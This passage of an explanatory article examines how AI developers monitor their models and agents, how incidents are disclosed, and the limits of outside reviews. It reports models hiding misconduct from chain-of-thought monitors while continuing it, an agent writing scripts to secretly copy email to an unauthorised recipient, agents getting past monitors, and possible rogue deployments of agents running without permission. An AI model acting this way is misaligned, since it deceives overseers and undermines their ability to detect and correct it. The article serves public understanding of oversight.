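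OpenAI tests its monitors with past incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts, but its October description gives no detection rates. The system it describes has two layers. The first uses classifiers that need little compute to look for worrying patterns inside the model. Traffic that they flag goes to the second layer, where another AI model reads what the agent wrote and did. To look for misses in real traffic, OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the traffic that the classifiers did not flag.

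An airport could do the same by searching one in twenty of the bags that its screeners had cleared. If the classifiers cleared ten million exchanges in a hypothetical month, the second layer would read 500,000 of them. If it found two serious cases, the classifiers probably missed about 40. If it found none, the rule of three would put an upper limit of about 60 on the number of missed cases that the second layer would have recognised. These estimates leave out cases that neither layer would recognise, and OpenAI would have to plant serious cases to estimate how many of those there are.

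OpenAI can wake someone at any hour over an alert from the training of its most advanced models, but it has too many false alarms to do this for every alert. It also has less information about how customers use its models, because it monitors only some of the ways they connect and has promised some of them that it won't keep their data.

Alerts can also fall because a model has learned to hide misconduct. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it. If training penalises a model whenever this reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may stop writing about the misconduct but continue doing it. OpenAI cites earlier research in which it observed this, and for that reason it doesn't change a model's training score when the monitors flag something. It also says that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals.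 Fewer alerts from a newer model could therefore mean that it behaves better or that it conceals more.

### Public lists of incidents

People outside the companies learn only about the incidents that someone discloses, and often late. Hugging Face's systems were under attack from 11 to 13 July, and Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control': Stuart Russell's warning about AI agents rings true* reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July. Anthropic discovered its earliest incident at least twelve weeks after it happened.

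Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a list of publicly reported cases in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators didn't intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), the list contained 59 incidents on 30 October, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days.

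A delay this long makes recent months look safer than they were. If half of all disclosures take more than 70 days, a list compiled on 30 October will include only about half of the incidents from 21 August that eventually become public, and a smaller share of those from September. The true median is probably longer than 70 days, because the calculation can't include incidents that are still secret.

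Most entries also lack the details needed to judge a safeguard. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12%, or about seven of the 59, gave the exact model and version. Calculating a model's failure rate requires knowing which model failed and how much people used it, but a list of incidents doesn't show how much use went well.

Other counts are very different. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, included six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in November, California's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones, citing Axios, says that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents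 in which models got past monitors and guardrails. Most of these were not public, and nobody is known to have suffered tangible harm from them.

The 59 public incidents and the tens of thousands are counts of different things, so dividing one by the other doesn't show what share of incidents become public. The result, well under 1%, is therefore not good evidence that AI incidents go unreported as equipment problems in American hospitals did in the 1980s, when few reached the FDA. The largest count includes behaviour that the companies provoked on purpose in safety tests, while Manifold's list is limited to harmful actions that the operators did not intend. Two independent lists of the same kind of incident would allow a proper estimate, using the method for comparing a manufacturer's file with repair shops' records, but matching the entries would be difficult because so few of them name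 the model.

Disclosures of near misses may be more useful than the totals. On 18 November, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so nobody was harmed, and no outsider could have found out without the report. OpenAI suspected, but wasn't sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions. Like the damaged O-rings on the space shuttle, such a case gives engineers something to investigate before an accident, if they treat it as a warning.

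### Reviewers inside the companies

Voluntary reviews can also have gaps. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies monitored them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

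METR discloses that any company could have left the exercise without the public finding out, at any time before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also remove private information. METR also acknowledges that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main conclusions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

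Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's March review of the sabotage report. It had the same right over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, but removed nothing from it. Still, if a company can block reviews, a reader who sees only favourable ones can't tell whether it blocked unfavourable ones.

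Access has since improved. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. In the first of these, the November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR based this on extensive private data, whereas its earlier review of Opus 4.6 had relied partly on a lack of public reports. The newer finding was less favourable to Anthropic, but better access may not be the reason, because the models were also different.

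OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion, which means covertly working against their developers.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not provoke subversion.
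3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did plan subversion, its reasoning would be detectable.

The third claim is a clean record, and it depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose a model attempts subversion ten times in four months. If the monitors have a 90% chance of detecting each attempt, independently of the others, they will almost certainly catch at least one. If the chance is 5%, they will miss all ten about 60% of the time, and Apollo might find nothing in the logs. Planting subversion attempts in the same traffic would help show which detection rate is closer to the truth, provided the planted attempts are as hard to recognise as a model's own.
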